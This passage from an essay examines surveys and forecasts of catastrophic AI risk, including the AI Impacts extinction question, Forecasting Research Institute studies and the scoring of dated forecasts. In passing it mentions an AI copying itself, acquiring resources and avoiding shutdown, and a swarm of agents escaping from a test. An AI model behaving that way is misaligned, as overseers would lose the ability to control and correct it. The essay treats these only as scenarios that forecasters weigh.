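AI Impacts, which runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers, tries to avoid this problem by inviting everyone it can find who has published at certain venues. Katja Grace, who wrote the counterarguments to the case for AI risk, leads the survey. For the latest round, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face.

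Researchers in the survey estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation does not mention risk and that few people who start the survey drop out. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that campaigners did not inflate the result, but it also suggests that the figure does not depend much on whether respondents have thought about how a catastrophe would happen.

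Respondents can answer the question without saying how the catastrophe would happen. A researcher who fears an engineered virus and one who fears a gradual loss of influence can both answer 10 per cent. A preference for slower development doesn't reveal what people fear either. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of researchers preferred a slower pace and another 34 per cent a faster one. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

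The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When AI Impacts asked researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, their answers implied an even chance by 2042, but the date was 2098 when it asked about the automation of every occupation. Answers about extinction have varied much less with the wording, though AI Impacts still calls its forecasts rough estimates.

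Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This presumably applies to his own figures too. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of a similar catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others considered it low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

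AI models also give the usual estimate of 10 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked hundreds of models the AI Impacts question and analysed the answers of 241. Their agreement with the researchers' estimate doesn't confirm it, because the models probably learned from text that contains it. The models also had to choose the most likely main cause from four categories. Each model answered five times at each of its settings, and in 28 per cent of cases the five answers did not all name the same cause.

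### Surveys that ask about routes

The AI Impacts survey asked researchers how concerned they were about particular scenarios over the next thirty years. False information worried them most, and 83 per cent said it warranted substantial or extreme concern. About 70 per cent said the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers do not rank the routes to extinction. A researcher may worry about fake videos because they are already common, yet think they will never kill anyone.

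In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. It asked them to estimate the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while members of the public said 35 per cent.

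Both specialist groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a roughly 16 per cent chance of one by then, much lower than the Axios insiders' expectations suggest.

The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This is some of the clearest survey evidence that informed people take the accident model seriously, because infrastructure errors can happen without a malicious person or an AI with hostile goals.

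But the forecast would come true if an AI error brought down one airliner with 60 people aboard, and hardly anyone would call that an AI Chernobyl. The same panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates rise to 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100. The routes that forecasters named for the smaller event do not explain how these larger losses would happen.

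The forecasters' written reasons help a little. The forecasters disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach 10 per cent of humanity, and some expected earlier disasters to prompt protective rules first. A single probability would not show this disagreement about a barrier.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to rate each of 24 risks separately. They could see one another's reasons and revise their answers over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse.

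"Dangerous capabilities" ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent. The category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures, so its ranking cannot show whether the experts thought misuse more likely than an accident. According to the study, the experts may also have imagined different causal pathways to the same loss.

Its figure for this one category is higher than the roughly 16 per cent that the institute's experts gave for a loss from any AI cause, even though their threshold for loss was generally lower. The figures may differ partly because one study reports means and the other medians, and because only one counts intangible harms. Neither percentage is a measured frequency.

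### Which arguments people find persuasive

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) presented each argument with objections and invited readers to vote on it. Some of the arguments describe part of how a catastrophe could happen. In one, AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. Another describes no mechanism and rests on the claim that AI will have very large effects, which generally raise the chance of large risks.

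A vote on such a list can show which arguments appeal to the people who choose to vote, but not which route is most likely, since an argument may be persuasive just because it is easy to follow. Grace and Young also caution that several of the arguments concern the same causal pathway, so a reader who accepts five of them may not have found five separate dangers.

One of the ten is expert opinion itself, which makes surveys harder to interpret. If researchers raise their estimates because an earlier survey showed that other researchers were worried, the next survey will partly measure that influence.

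The Forecasting Research Institute tested persuasion more directly in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated for months and could win rewards for persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other very much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

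In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group, mostly AI specialists, and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical group, mostly experienced forecasters. They looked for questions whose answers would be known before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

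An AI copying itself is a causal step, and Anthropic and Palisade have since begun to test parts of it. But the participants expected that learning whether an AI could do this would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between them by only about one point on average. Discussing the steps helped them find something to investigate but didn't bring them much closer to agreement, because the sceptics could accept that an AI might copy itself and still doubt everything that had to happen afterwards.

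The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30 per cent chance and the worried group 40 per cent. So part of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

### Agreeing on a number and on nothing else

Two forecasters can give the same probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose both put the chance that AI agents cause a national blackout next year at 1 per cent:

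| Step, if the earlier ones happen | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack a power company | 50% | 5% |
| They get into its control network | 10% | 40% |
| The failure spreads across the country | 20% | 50% |
| National blackout | 1% | 1% |

Two forecasters can give the same final estimate for different reasons. Suppose the first thinks that agents misbehave easily but that grids are well protected, and the second thinks the opposite. If agents then attack a power company, the first should raise her estimate to 2 per cent and the second should raise his to 20 per cent. A survey that recorded only the final figure would have shown them in perfect agreement before the attack.

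An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe can be useful even if it doesn't explain how the catastrophe would happen. AI Impacts correctly argues that its surveys disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A government could also use a probability to decide how much to spend on general precautions, though the probability alone wouldn't help it choose between testing AI agents and strengthening the power grid.

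### When the date arrives

A forecast with a date and a specified loss can be scored even if it includes no mechanism. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI models reached it in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, both very poor.

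That result is a reason to doubt forecasters who expect slow progress, but a weaker reason to doubt their estimates of catastrophic risk, which also depend on defences, politics and recovery. Grace and Young note that, as far as they know, none of the groups people usually consult has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

Other dated warnings are as hard to score as Hinton's. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials that its Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". Even after the year ends, nobody can score that warning without knowing how likely such attacks were before. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire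 cyber threat warning* (2026). Because these companies put their names to the warning, they are easier to hold to account than anonymous insiders, but "months" doesn't give a specific date for checking it.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows why exact terms matter. The institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

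The insiders' forecast needs similar terms. Someone could adopt the institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion and set the deadline at 9 October 2027. If nothing that bad happened by then, the result would count heavily against an insider who had given a 90 per cent chance, since someone who had said 10 per cent would have considered that result nine times as likely. It would be only weak evidence for a forecast of 10 per cent over one of 20 per cent.

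A correct forecast would not prove that the forecaster understood the cause. Curi mentions both a swarm of agents escaping from a test and a criminal misusing available models. As an example of what one person can do, she cites a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. If a similar criminal crippled a payment system in 2027, an insider who had expected an escaped swarm would have predicted the date correctly but not the cause. Insiders could make their forecasts easier to judge by recording now which of the two they expect.
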